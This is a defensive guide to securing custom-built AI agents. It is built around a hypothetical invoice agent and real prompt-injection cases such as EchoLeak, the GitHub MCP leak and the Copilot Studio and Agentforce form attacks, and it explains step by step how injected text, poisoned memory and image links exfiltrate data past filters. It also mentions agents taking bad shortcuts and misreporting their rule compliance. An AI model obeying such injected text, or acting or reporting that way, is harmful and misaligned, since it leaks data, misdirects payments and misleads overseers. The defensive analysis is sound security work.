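# Security of custom-built AI agents: attack surface, secure development and runtime controls

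## What a custom-built AI agent is and why its security differs from that of other software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, and reads the result. A language model on its own only produces text. Once a program connects it to a mail account, a database or a payment system, its output can send emails, change records and move money. Many organisations buy finished agents, such as an assistant inside an office suite. Others assemble custom-built agents for their own use, either in code or on a low-code platform, where staff put software together from ready-made blocks with little programming.

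In March 2025, the research firm Gartner published *How to Secure Custom-Built AI Agents* by Dionisio Zumerle and Jeremy D'Hoinne. In the summary, which the security vendor Dynamo AI (2025) quotes, they urge security leaders to adapt their secure development and runtime practices to the new attack surfaces (the points at which an attacker can influence a system). Gartner's guidance page *Cybersecurity and AI* adds that an agent's actions depend on a probabilistic model, which makes them harder to predict and their risk harder to manage.

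### The parts of an agent and one complete run

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. The model plans and picks actions. Memory holds knowledge and records of earlier actions. Tools connect the agent to its environment. Retrieval tools fetch information, and execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or writing a file. The developers also write instructions that tell the model what its job is, and ordinary code runs the loop that connects all these parts.

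The model's context is everything it reads before choosing its next action: instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results. The model responds with text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request to run a function with certain arguments. Ordinary code receives the request and executes it, so the model never accesses the database directly, and the code can refuse the request.

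A hypothetical invoice agent reads 2,000 supplier emails a day, looks up orders, writes replies, keeps notes on suppliers and proposes 300 payments a day to the accounts department. The run described next is also hypothetical.

1. A packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,180 against order 7716. Ordinary code notices the new message and starts a run.
2. The code assembles the context from the developers' instructions, a description of each tool, and the text of the email and its attachment.
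3. The model produces a tool call: look up order 7716. The code runs the query and appends the result, which shows an order for €4,180 and a delivery that the warehouse has confirmed.
4. The model, now with a longer context, calls for the agent's notes on this supplier. They list its usual sender addresses and bank account.
5. The model calls the payment tool with a supplier, an amount, an account and a reference. The code puts the proposal in the accounts department's queue.
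6. The model calls the mail tool to confirm receipt and the memory tool to add a note. Its next output contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

The trace of a run is the ordered record of what the agent read, which tools it called with which arguments, and what those tools returned.

By step 5 the context holds text from several sources. The company's developers wrote the instructions. Anyone who knows the mailbox address could have written the email, so it is untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. The notes are harder to classify because they are kept in the company's own storage, but the agent wrote them from earlier supplier emails and they may still contain a supplier's wording.

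The tool descriptions can come from outside too. Many agents discover and call tools on separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. If the company's order system had an MCP server, the agent would request a list of its tools and receive text giving a look-up function's name, description and expected arguments. Gartner (2026) warned in an April forecast of AI security incidents that MCP's designers put interoperability, ease of use and flexibility first.

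A conventional invoice program could also do all of this work. According to Kim and colleagues, however, programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent determines its workflow as it runs, based on the task and the context. A strange email might crash the conventional program or end up in an error folder. Unless the program had a programming flaw, the email would not make it look up a different supplier, rewrite a note and then propose a payment, because no one wrote that sequence. An agent can carry out any sequence of the tool calls it is permitted to make.

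### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word, and joins them in one sequence. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The developers' instructions and the supplier's email enter the computation in the same way. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) point out that the platform provider, application developer, user and possibly an adversary all write into this sequence, and that the model attends to every token "with the same architectural privilege".

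Databases once had a problem that looks similar. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no such fix, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between instructions and data. Filters, special training and markings around the data all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

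Model makers use role tags to label each stretch of text as system instruction, user message or tool output, and they train the model to rank these by priority, a scheme known as the instruction hierarchy. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating the two. Neither prompt wording nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and was still useful. Training has advanced since then, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary brittle, citing recent evaluations of commercial models.

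A likely reason is that how a text sounds affects the role a model assigns to it more than its role tag does, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the tags determined the role the model assigned, the classifier should have reported tool output, but in four models it still assigned a 76–88% probability to "user". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, under stated test conditions) rose from 2% where the planted text registered least as user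 text to 70% where it registered most.

Some evidence points the other way, including some from the same paper. Plain planted commands succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts against most of the models, so training clearly helps. Ye and colleagues think it teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, because success rose to 56–70% when the planted text imitated a more trusted source. Their internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether the largest models separate instructions from other text more reliably is an open question. Either way, someone building an agent today can expect the separation to hold often, but nobody can guarantee it.

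A prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The user types a direct injection, while an indirect injection is hidden in content that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. For the invoice agent, it could be a sentence in an attachment instructing the agent to record a new bank account.

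The supplier who writes that sentence has no access to the payment queue, but if the sentence works, the supplier is using the agent's access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone who lacks them tricks into using them on their behalf. The trick doesn't require hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

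David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should assume an attacker could, at worst, do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. This makes the old principle of least privilege, giving each component only the access its task requires and only for as long as required, more important than usual. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of violations are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invoice agent needs to read orders and propose payments, but it does not need to edit orders or release payments.

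### Why the same email can lead to different actions

A conventional program normally takes the same steps each time it runs on the same input and stored data. An agent may take different steps, for several reasons that require different remedies.

One is chance, because software draws the next token at random from the probabilities the model has computed, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token, and at zero the software always takes that token. The output of hosted models still varies at zero, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and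 the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all later text builds on that choice. An organisation that runs its own model can engineer this variation away, though the model then runs somewhat slower, but a customer of a hosted model can't control how busy the server is.

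*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs of the same task by giving six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. The first measure compares the sequence of tools in two runs. It divides the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracts the result from 1. If one run of the invoice agent makes four calls and another skips only the supplier notes, the pair scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average was 0.87. The second measure compares the arguments of two calls by dividing the number of name-and-value pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs in both together. It averaged 0.69 overall and 0.52 on vaguely worded tasks.

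Varying arguments did no measurable harm in that experiment. The differences were mostly in phrasing or date format, and they did not predict whether a task succeeded, whereas differences in tool sequences did. It would be a mistake to apply this result to payments, because the score ignores how much a difference matters. Two calls that each have three arguments and disagree on one score 0.5, whether the disagreement is between "Inv 77" and "INV-77" or over the bank account. The experiment also used older models, at a temperature of 1.0. Newer models look steadier on average. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rate of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across three complete repetitions of a benchmark. But an average over many tasks can stay the same while individual tasks, such as a payment, succeed in one run and fail in the next.

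The context also changes as the agent's notes grow every day, so two identical emails a week apart reach the model with different context. Even harmless maintenance can change how an agent behaves. When *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added irrelevant tools, agents began to make failing calls, although the original tools still did the same things.

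Finally, the model may change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the model's address. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o that showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in any of eight repetitions in June. The paper infers from this single case that the model was silently updated. Openly replacing one model with another carries a similar risk. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) kept an agent's persona, memory and rules fixed while swapping the model, in 5,760 test runs across 12 regulated domains. Some swaps shifted the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. Every model's self-report indicated full compliance with the rules,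 so asking an agent whether it still follows its policy does not establish that it does.

### Who is responsible for which part

The vendor of a purchased assistant designs the loop, writes most of the instructions and tests the product. The customer decides what data to connect and who may use it. A company that builds its own agent takes over most of the vendor's work. The table shows a typical division, though contracts differ.

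| Part | Purchased assistant | Custom-built on a low-code platform | Custom-built in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its updates | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider, unless the organisation hosts the model |
| Loop and built-in safeguards | Vendor | Platform | Organisation |
| Instructions | Vendor, with customer settings | Employee who builds the agent | Organisation's developers |
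| Tools and connectors | Vendor supplies, customer enables | Platform supplies, employee selects | Organisation's developers |
| Access to company data and systems | Customer | Organisation, often through the employee's choices | Organisation |
| Testing for the actual task | Customer, on top of the vendor's tests | Organisation | Organisation |
| Monitoring and recovery | Vendor and customer | Organisation, with the platform's logs | Organisation |

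The Australian Signals Directorate addresses its design advice mainly to developers, and its deployment and operation advice mainly to vendors and operators. A company with a custom-built agent is both developer and operator, so both sets of advice apply to it. It also cannot rely on the model provider's evaluations, because *Test Before You Deploy* notes that they cannot anticipate what a particular application needs. For example, no provider has tested whether its latest update still matches invoices to this company's orders.

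Responsibility for security is easiest to overlook for agents in the low-code column. An accounts clerk who assembles an invoice agent from ready-made connectors has made decisions about permissions and untrusted content, perhaps without noticing, and the security team may not know the agent exists. In *Gartner Identifies Six Steps to Manage AI Agent Sprawl*, Gartner (2026) recommends a central inventory and rules on who may build and share agents and which connectors they may use. It advises against relying on bans, since employees who cannot work with approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, Gartner also calls for a named owner for each agent's code.

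The owner's work has a sensible order because most steps depend on earlier ones. The owner first maps where outside text can enter and what it could reach from there. Using that map, the owner can estimate the risk of an agent whose next action is uncertain, then decide how much freedom, which identity and which permissions it should have. The owner then secures the tools, packages and platforms the agent depends on, and isolates its code, network access and memory. Only then is the system complete, so the owner can test it with attacks and decide whether to release it. After release, code outside the model checks each proposed action, and people watch the traces, ready to stop the agent and repair what it has done.

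## Mapping the ways an attacker can reach the agent

The owner starts by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, where they could get in and what they could do from there. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to build one while planning a deployment, using current catalogues of attacks such as those from OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, and MITRE, an American research organisation. The catalogues are most useful for checking a finished threat model. They are a poor starting point because they don't include details specific to this company, such as its mailbox or the suppliers' bank accounts that its agent keeps in its notes.

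### Listing sources, writers and actions

Mapping begins with three lists. The first is everything the agent reads. For the hypothetical invoice agent, that means emails and their attachments, order records, its notes on suppliers, the descriptions and results of its tools, and the developers' instructions. The second is everyone who can write to each of these sources. The third is every action the agent can take, which here means looking up orders, reading and writing notes, sending emails, and proposing payments.

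The second list is the easiest to get wrong. Only the agent writes to the supplier notes, so a first draft would show one trusted writer, even though the notes draw on supplier emails. To correct the list, the owner takes each source the agent can write to and adds everyone who can write to anything the agent reads, repeating this until the list stops changing. Anyone who knows the mailbox address then counts as a writer of the supplier notes. The order records keep their short list of purchasing and warehouse staff because the agent can only read them. If a developer later lets the agent correct typing errors in orders, the order records immediately become untrusted content, even though no outsider has gained a login.

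Next, the owner maps the paths from sources to actions. Five sources and five actions give 25 pairs, and for each pair the owner asks what the worst possible text in that source could make the agent do with that action. The owner also has to follow chains of actions, especially those that end somewhere an outsider can read. For example, a hostile email that triggers an order look-up does little harm by itself, since the result only goes back into the agent's context. But if the agent then sends a reply, that reply can reveal a competitor's prices to a supplier.

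### Seven design choices that set the exposure

Kim and colleagues offer a quick way to judge how exposed a design is. They rate an agent on seven dimensions, each a scale from least to most flexible, and argue that more flexibility generally makes an agent less secure. The last column of the table shows the ratings for the hypothetical invoice agent.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible | Invoice agent |
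|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No external data | Any external data | Most: anyone can email it |
| Memory | None | Lasts across sessions | Most: its notes are permanent |
| Tools | None | Any tool | Middle: a known set |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | The model decides the steps | Most |
| Access to sensitive data | None | Any sensitive data | Middle: orders, prices, bank accounts |
| Actions | Text only | Retrieval and execution | Most: sends mail, proposes payments |
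| User interface | Text only | Interactive web elements | Depends on what the payment queue's page displays |

The first three dimensions determine how many places an attacker can enter. Workflow mainly affects how easily hostile text can redirect the model, and the last three determine how bad the consequences are. The invoice agent gets the highest rating on four of the seven dimensions, including some that affect entry points and some that affect consequences.

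The ratings are coarse. An agent that proposes payments and one that releases them both get the highest rating for actions, even though a clerk has to release the payments the first agent proposes. The ratings work better for comparing two designs for the same job than for deciding whether either is safe.

### Six attack vectors

Kim and colleagues also sort attackers by what they can access during an attack. An external adversary cannot interact with the agent but can alter something it will read. Three of the survey's six vectors fall into this category: indirect prompt injection, malicious data, and tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or hostile code in the tool itself.

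A user-level adversary can put text into the agent's own input, which makes direct prompt injection possible. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test booking agent, built on Microsoft's low-code platform, that gave up credit card data and booked a trip for $0 after a simple injection. The survey also includes cases in which someone else slips hostile text into an innocent user's request, for example through a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains a flaw in which Copilot could interpret text in a web address as an instruction once the victim clicked the link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another attack through a crafted address, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. A link that can open an agent with a question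 already filled in is therefore an input source, and whoever composed the link can write to the agent.

An internal adversary has access to components inside the agent and can use model poisoning, which trains a hidden trigger into the model, or memory poisoning, which plants false or hostile entries in the agent's memory. The survey describes these attacks as the most dangerous and the least practical. That seems fair for model poisoning, but under the rule about writers, a stranger can reach the invoice agent's notes by email without inside access.

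Malicious data contains no instructions, so a team worried about prompt injection is likely to give it too little attention. One of the survey's examples is an attacker-supplied value for a sensitive financial parameter. For the invoice agent, that could be an email in a supplier's name giving new bank details. Keeping notes on suppliers' accounts is part of the agent's job, so an agent that records the new details is following its developers' instructions. Even a model that never confused instructions with data would record them. Kim and colleagues leave malicious data out of their list of vectors that lead to unauthorised actions, although their example could lead to one.

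### One injection, followed through the invoice agent

Suppose an attacker wants to receive the company's next payment to a packaging supplier. Each step of the attack depends on a condition that the company could have checked beforehand.

1. The attacker emails an attachment containing a sentence that tells the agent to record a new bank account for the supplier. *Condition: the mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and every message starts a run.*
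2. Ordinary code copies the attachment's text into the context. *Condition: no filter removes the sentence, or the filter misses it.*
3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction. *Condition: the model fails, on this occasion, to separate instructions from data.*
4. The model calls the memory tool, which stores the new account. *Condition: a run that has read untrusted content may still write notes, and no code compares the account with another record.*
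5. A week later the real supplier sends a real invoice. The agent finds the matching order, reads its notes and proposes the right amount to the wrong account. *Condition: the agent takes account numbers from notes that it can edit itself.*
6. A clerk approves the payment. *Condition: the queue does not show that the account is new, and everything else on the screen is correct.*

The attack fails if any of these conditions is missing. Only the third depends on the model's judgement, and the owner cannot settle it in advance. The fifth is a design decision. If the agent had to take account numbers from a register that only the accounts department can edit, a false note would no longer redirect a payment. That change would also prevent the polite email about a new bank from working, since it skips step 3 but needs steps 4 to 6.

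The week between steps 4 and 5 makes the attack hard to investigate. The trace of the payment run contains a genuine email, a genuine order and a note in the agent's own words. The hostile sentence is in the trace of an earlier run, which nobody had a reason to read.

### EchoLeak: data leaving without a tool call

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant, but like many custom-built agents, it combines outside email and internal data in one context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft (CVE-2025-32711).

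The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched the mailbox, files and chats for relevant text and could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential material. The email covered many workplace topics, which made it more likely to turn up in a search. Its instructions led the model to put sensitive data in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

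The attack got past several protections. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injections, but the email read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages on request. The email could also stop Copilot from naming it as a source.

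In terms of the seven dimensions, Copilot retrieved data and produced text here, without calling an email tool or changing a file. The user interface carried out the rest of the attack. The owner's list of actions therefore has to include whatever other software does with the agent's output. If the payment queue is a web page that loads images from the reference field, the invoice agent has a route to the internet that no developer intended.

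Ravia calls the underlying problem a "scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. He argues that defenders need this narrower category because "prompt injection" is too broad to build a specific defence on. He also claims that no existing public guardrail stops such violations, but this warrants some caution because Aim was offering its own. The mechanism is better supported, since *EchoLeak*, a scholarly case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes the same chain, in which a single email evades one protection after another.

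The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further problems in May (Fortune, 2025).

### The GitHub case: every component working as designed

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server to work with an account holding both public and private repositories. The researchers posted an issue containing an injection on a public demonstration repository, then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

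The agent read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the demonstration user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, the program running the agent asks for confirmation before each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

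The danger in this case came from combining, in a single session, text that strangers can write, data that they must not see, and a place where they can read what the agent publishes. No tool was malicious, and GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching its server, which correctly carried out requests from an authorised account. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session. This blocks the path from a public issue to a private repository even if the model obeys the injection, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

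Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning does not depend on it and also applies to invoices. A run that starts with one supplier's email rarely needs another supplier's orders or notes, so the company could deny the agent access to them with little loss.

### Copilot Studio and Agentforce: forms as a way in

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce to build their own agents, so flaws in these platforms are directly relevant to the invoice agent. In April 2026 the security firm Capsule Security disclosed injection flaws in both. Attackers could type instructions into a form, and the agent that processed the form would follow them. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that company data could end up on an attacker's server as a result. A form is easy to leave off a list of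 sources because the person who set it up probably thinks of it as a way to collect names and comments.

MITRE's official record of the Microsoft flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The attacker needed no login and no help from a user. The record classes the flaw as command injection. That label can lead readers to make the same misleading comparison with conventional software that David C warns about for SQL injection.

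Both companies issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), but it is less clear how completely they work. Claw Times, a secondary source, claims that data could still leave Copilot Studio after Microsoft's fix, which the official record does not confirm. It also quotes Salesforce as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and reports that the company had turned on human confirmation by default for email-based actions. Limiting the claim to one scenario is reasonable, because researchers at Noma Security had already shown in September 2025 how to steal Agentforce data through a public web form for sales enquiries, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes.

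An older demonstration is even closer to the invoice agent. In 2025 Zenity Labs built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created in Copilot Studio. One email containing an injection could make the replica send customer data to the attacker. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose writer is openly suspicious of overhyped security research, still calls the report "sobering". Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises the decision to let any email trigger the agent. Restricting an invoice mailbox to known senders would help, but it would also block new suppliers, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over a known supplier's account.

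All these cases are demonstrations by security researchers. They show that the paths exist in widely used products, but not how often criminals use them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Copilot Studio flaw in January 2026, but Capsule Security had not yet published its findings.

### Checking the map against two lists

Once the owner has drawn the paths, a general checklist can reveal what is missing. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, draws on input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, according to OWASP (2025). It has ten entries:

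- goal hijack, in which malicious content changes the agent's objective or decisions, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust in agents
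- rogue agents, which act on their own against their owner's intentions

Most of the hypothetical bank account attack fits these headings. Goal hijack covers steps 1 to 3, memory poisoning covers steps 4 and 5, and the entry on human trust is a reminder to examine the clerk's screen in step 6. That last entry is valuable because developers could easily stop mapping at human approval.

The examples in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) need more careful reading than its headings. The document classes the GitHub case as a supply chain vulnerability, but Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works even when every tool is trustworthy. An owner who followed OWASP's label might inspect the MCP server, find nothing wrong with it and leave the attack path open.

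The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance has five risk categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, the system checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on the result.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something harmful, whether an attacker manipulated it or it found a bad shortcut. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
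- **Structural:** one fault spreads through connected agents and tools, or an attacker exhausts the system's computing resources.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which component caused an action, or who should answer for it.

One of its scenarios resembles the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

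This list includes problems not named in OWASP's ten headings, such as permissions that nobody reviews after launch and logs too fragmented for anyone to explain a payment. It also includes attacks that only run up computing costs, which matter to a company whose agent starts a run for every incoming email. The list's breadth is a weakness, though, because prompt injection has no category of its own. It appears among the risks agents inherit from language models and again under behaviour, so a team could discuss all five categories without listing who can write to the mailbox.

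OWASP's entries are therefore more useful for examining individual paths, and the Five Eyes categories for examining how the company manages the agent. Neither list has a heading for false business data that contains no hidden instruction, so the owner has to add the email about a new bank account separately, drawing on the survey's six vectors or on experience of invoice fraud.

### The completed map of the invoice agent

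Every entry below is hypothetical. The last column gives the condition to remove first, which often differs from the flaw an attacker would notice.

| Source or exit | Who can write to it | Way in | Worst path | Condition that keeps the path open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Indirect injection | The agent looks up a competitor's orders and emails the prices to the attacker | One run can read every supplier's orders and write to any address |
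| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Malicious data | The agent records a false change of bank account and proposes a payment to it | Account numbers come from the agent's notes |
| Supplier notes | The agent, and through it anyone who can email it | Memory poisoning | A false note redirects payments for months | Notes do not show which email they came from, and nobody reviews them |
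| Order records | Purchasing and warehouse staff | Malicious data from an insider | A false delivery record supports a false invoice | One employee can create the order and confirm the delivery |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the tool's server | Tool poisoning | A changed description makes the agent send order data to the wrong tool | The agent accepts new descriptions without review |
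| Developers' instructions | Anyone who can change the agent's code | Internal access, outside the six vectors | An edit removes the rule that every invoice needs a matching order | One person can change the instructions alone |
| Staff questions, if the company adds a chat window | Staff, and anyone who can send them a link | Direct injection | A link makes the agent reveal orders that the attacker could not open | The window accepts text from a web address |
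| The model | The model provider | Model poisoning | A hidden trigger makes the agent propose payment of a false invoice | Payment proposals rest on the model's judgement alone |
| Payment queue page (exit) | The agent, and through it anyone who can email it | Indirect injection | A clerk's browser loads an image whose address contains order data | The page displays images and links from the agent's text |

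## Estimating risk when the agent's next action is not certain

The completed map has nine entries, and the company probably can't deal with all of them at once. To decide where to start, the owner needs a rough estimate of how often each path would lead to harm and how much that harm would cost.

An agent may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next because of sampling, additions to its notes or unannounced model updates, so one correct run does not show that the next will be correct. For the same reasons, a malicious email that failed this morning may work this afternoon. The owner therefore has to estimate how often the agent will make errors and how often attacks will succeed. A few short formulas are enough for most of these estimates.

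### What a clean test can show

Suppose the hypothetical company runs its invoice agent on 300 test invoices and finds no wrong payment proposals. Let p be the true chance of a failure on one invoice. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, the agent passes a single trial with probability 1 − p and all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices would therefore still pass all 300 trials about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

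If 300 trials are clean, meaning the agent never fails, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n clean trials, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. At 300 payments a day, a 1% failure rate means an average of three wrong proposals a day. The company would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

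The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. Trials on three hundred ordinary invoices don't measure how the agent handles hostile ones, and results from before a model update apply to a different agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safety test in which the model never attacked two planted services that offered a way to cheat. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

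### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 20 independent steps, it completes the task without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The run described in the first section had five tool calls, so it would be error-free about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). On a day with 300 such runs, about 15 would contain at least one wrong call. To complete 20 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

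These figures assume that nobody corrects a mistake. An agent that receives an error message from the order database can fix its query, so real runs may turn out better than the calculation predicts. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a clumsy confirmation email or a wrong bank account.

### What retries do for an attacker

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

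1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A hundred hostile emails would be only 5% of the invoice agent's daily mail, and an attacker could spread them over several weeks and many sender addresses.

### NIST's hijacking experiments

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released by the US standards institute NIST in January 2025, reports how much new attacks and retries matter. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments. In each scenario, an indirect injection is meant to divert the agent from a user's legitimate task to a harmful one.

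The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the office tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so someone who has never seen the invoice agent's instructions could still prepare a useful attack against it.

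Both measurements used the same model. A company that tested only with the known attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

For the retry experiment, NIST chose five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to an untrusted address to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25. The tasks differed widely in how often they succeeded and how much harm they would do. Data theft succeeded comparatively rarely, but NIST argues that it still deserves serious attention because it could do much more harm.

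Newer models resist injection far better, so 81% is too high an estimate for an agent built today. The gap between known and new attacks is the more lasting result. NIST has since repeated that security evaluations must keep changing, because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences.

### Where independence fails

With p = 57% and n = 25, the formula gives almost exactly 100%, but NIST measured 80%. An average success rate hides the attacks that almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose half of an attacker's goals are out of reach and each attempt at the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts at each goal. The attacker has actually achieved 43% of the goals by then, and further retries can never raise that above half.

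Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models with attacks, found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

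The formula can also underestimate the risk. In the formula, p is fixed, but an attacker who learns from failures can rewrite the email and raise p, as the new attacks in NIST's experiment did.

Dependence between runs also affects the damage. The invoice agent's runs all use the same model and notes, so a malicious sentence that works in one email will probably work in others, and one false note can divert every later payment meant for a supplier. Losses therefore come in clusters, and a month without losses is weak evidence that the next will be the same. The formula is a rough guide, and attack success rates measured at several numbers of attempts are preferable.

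### The rates that developers publish

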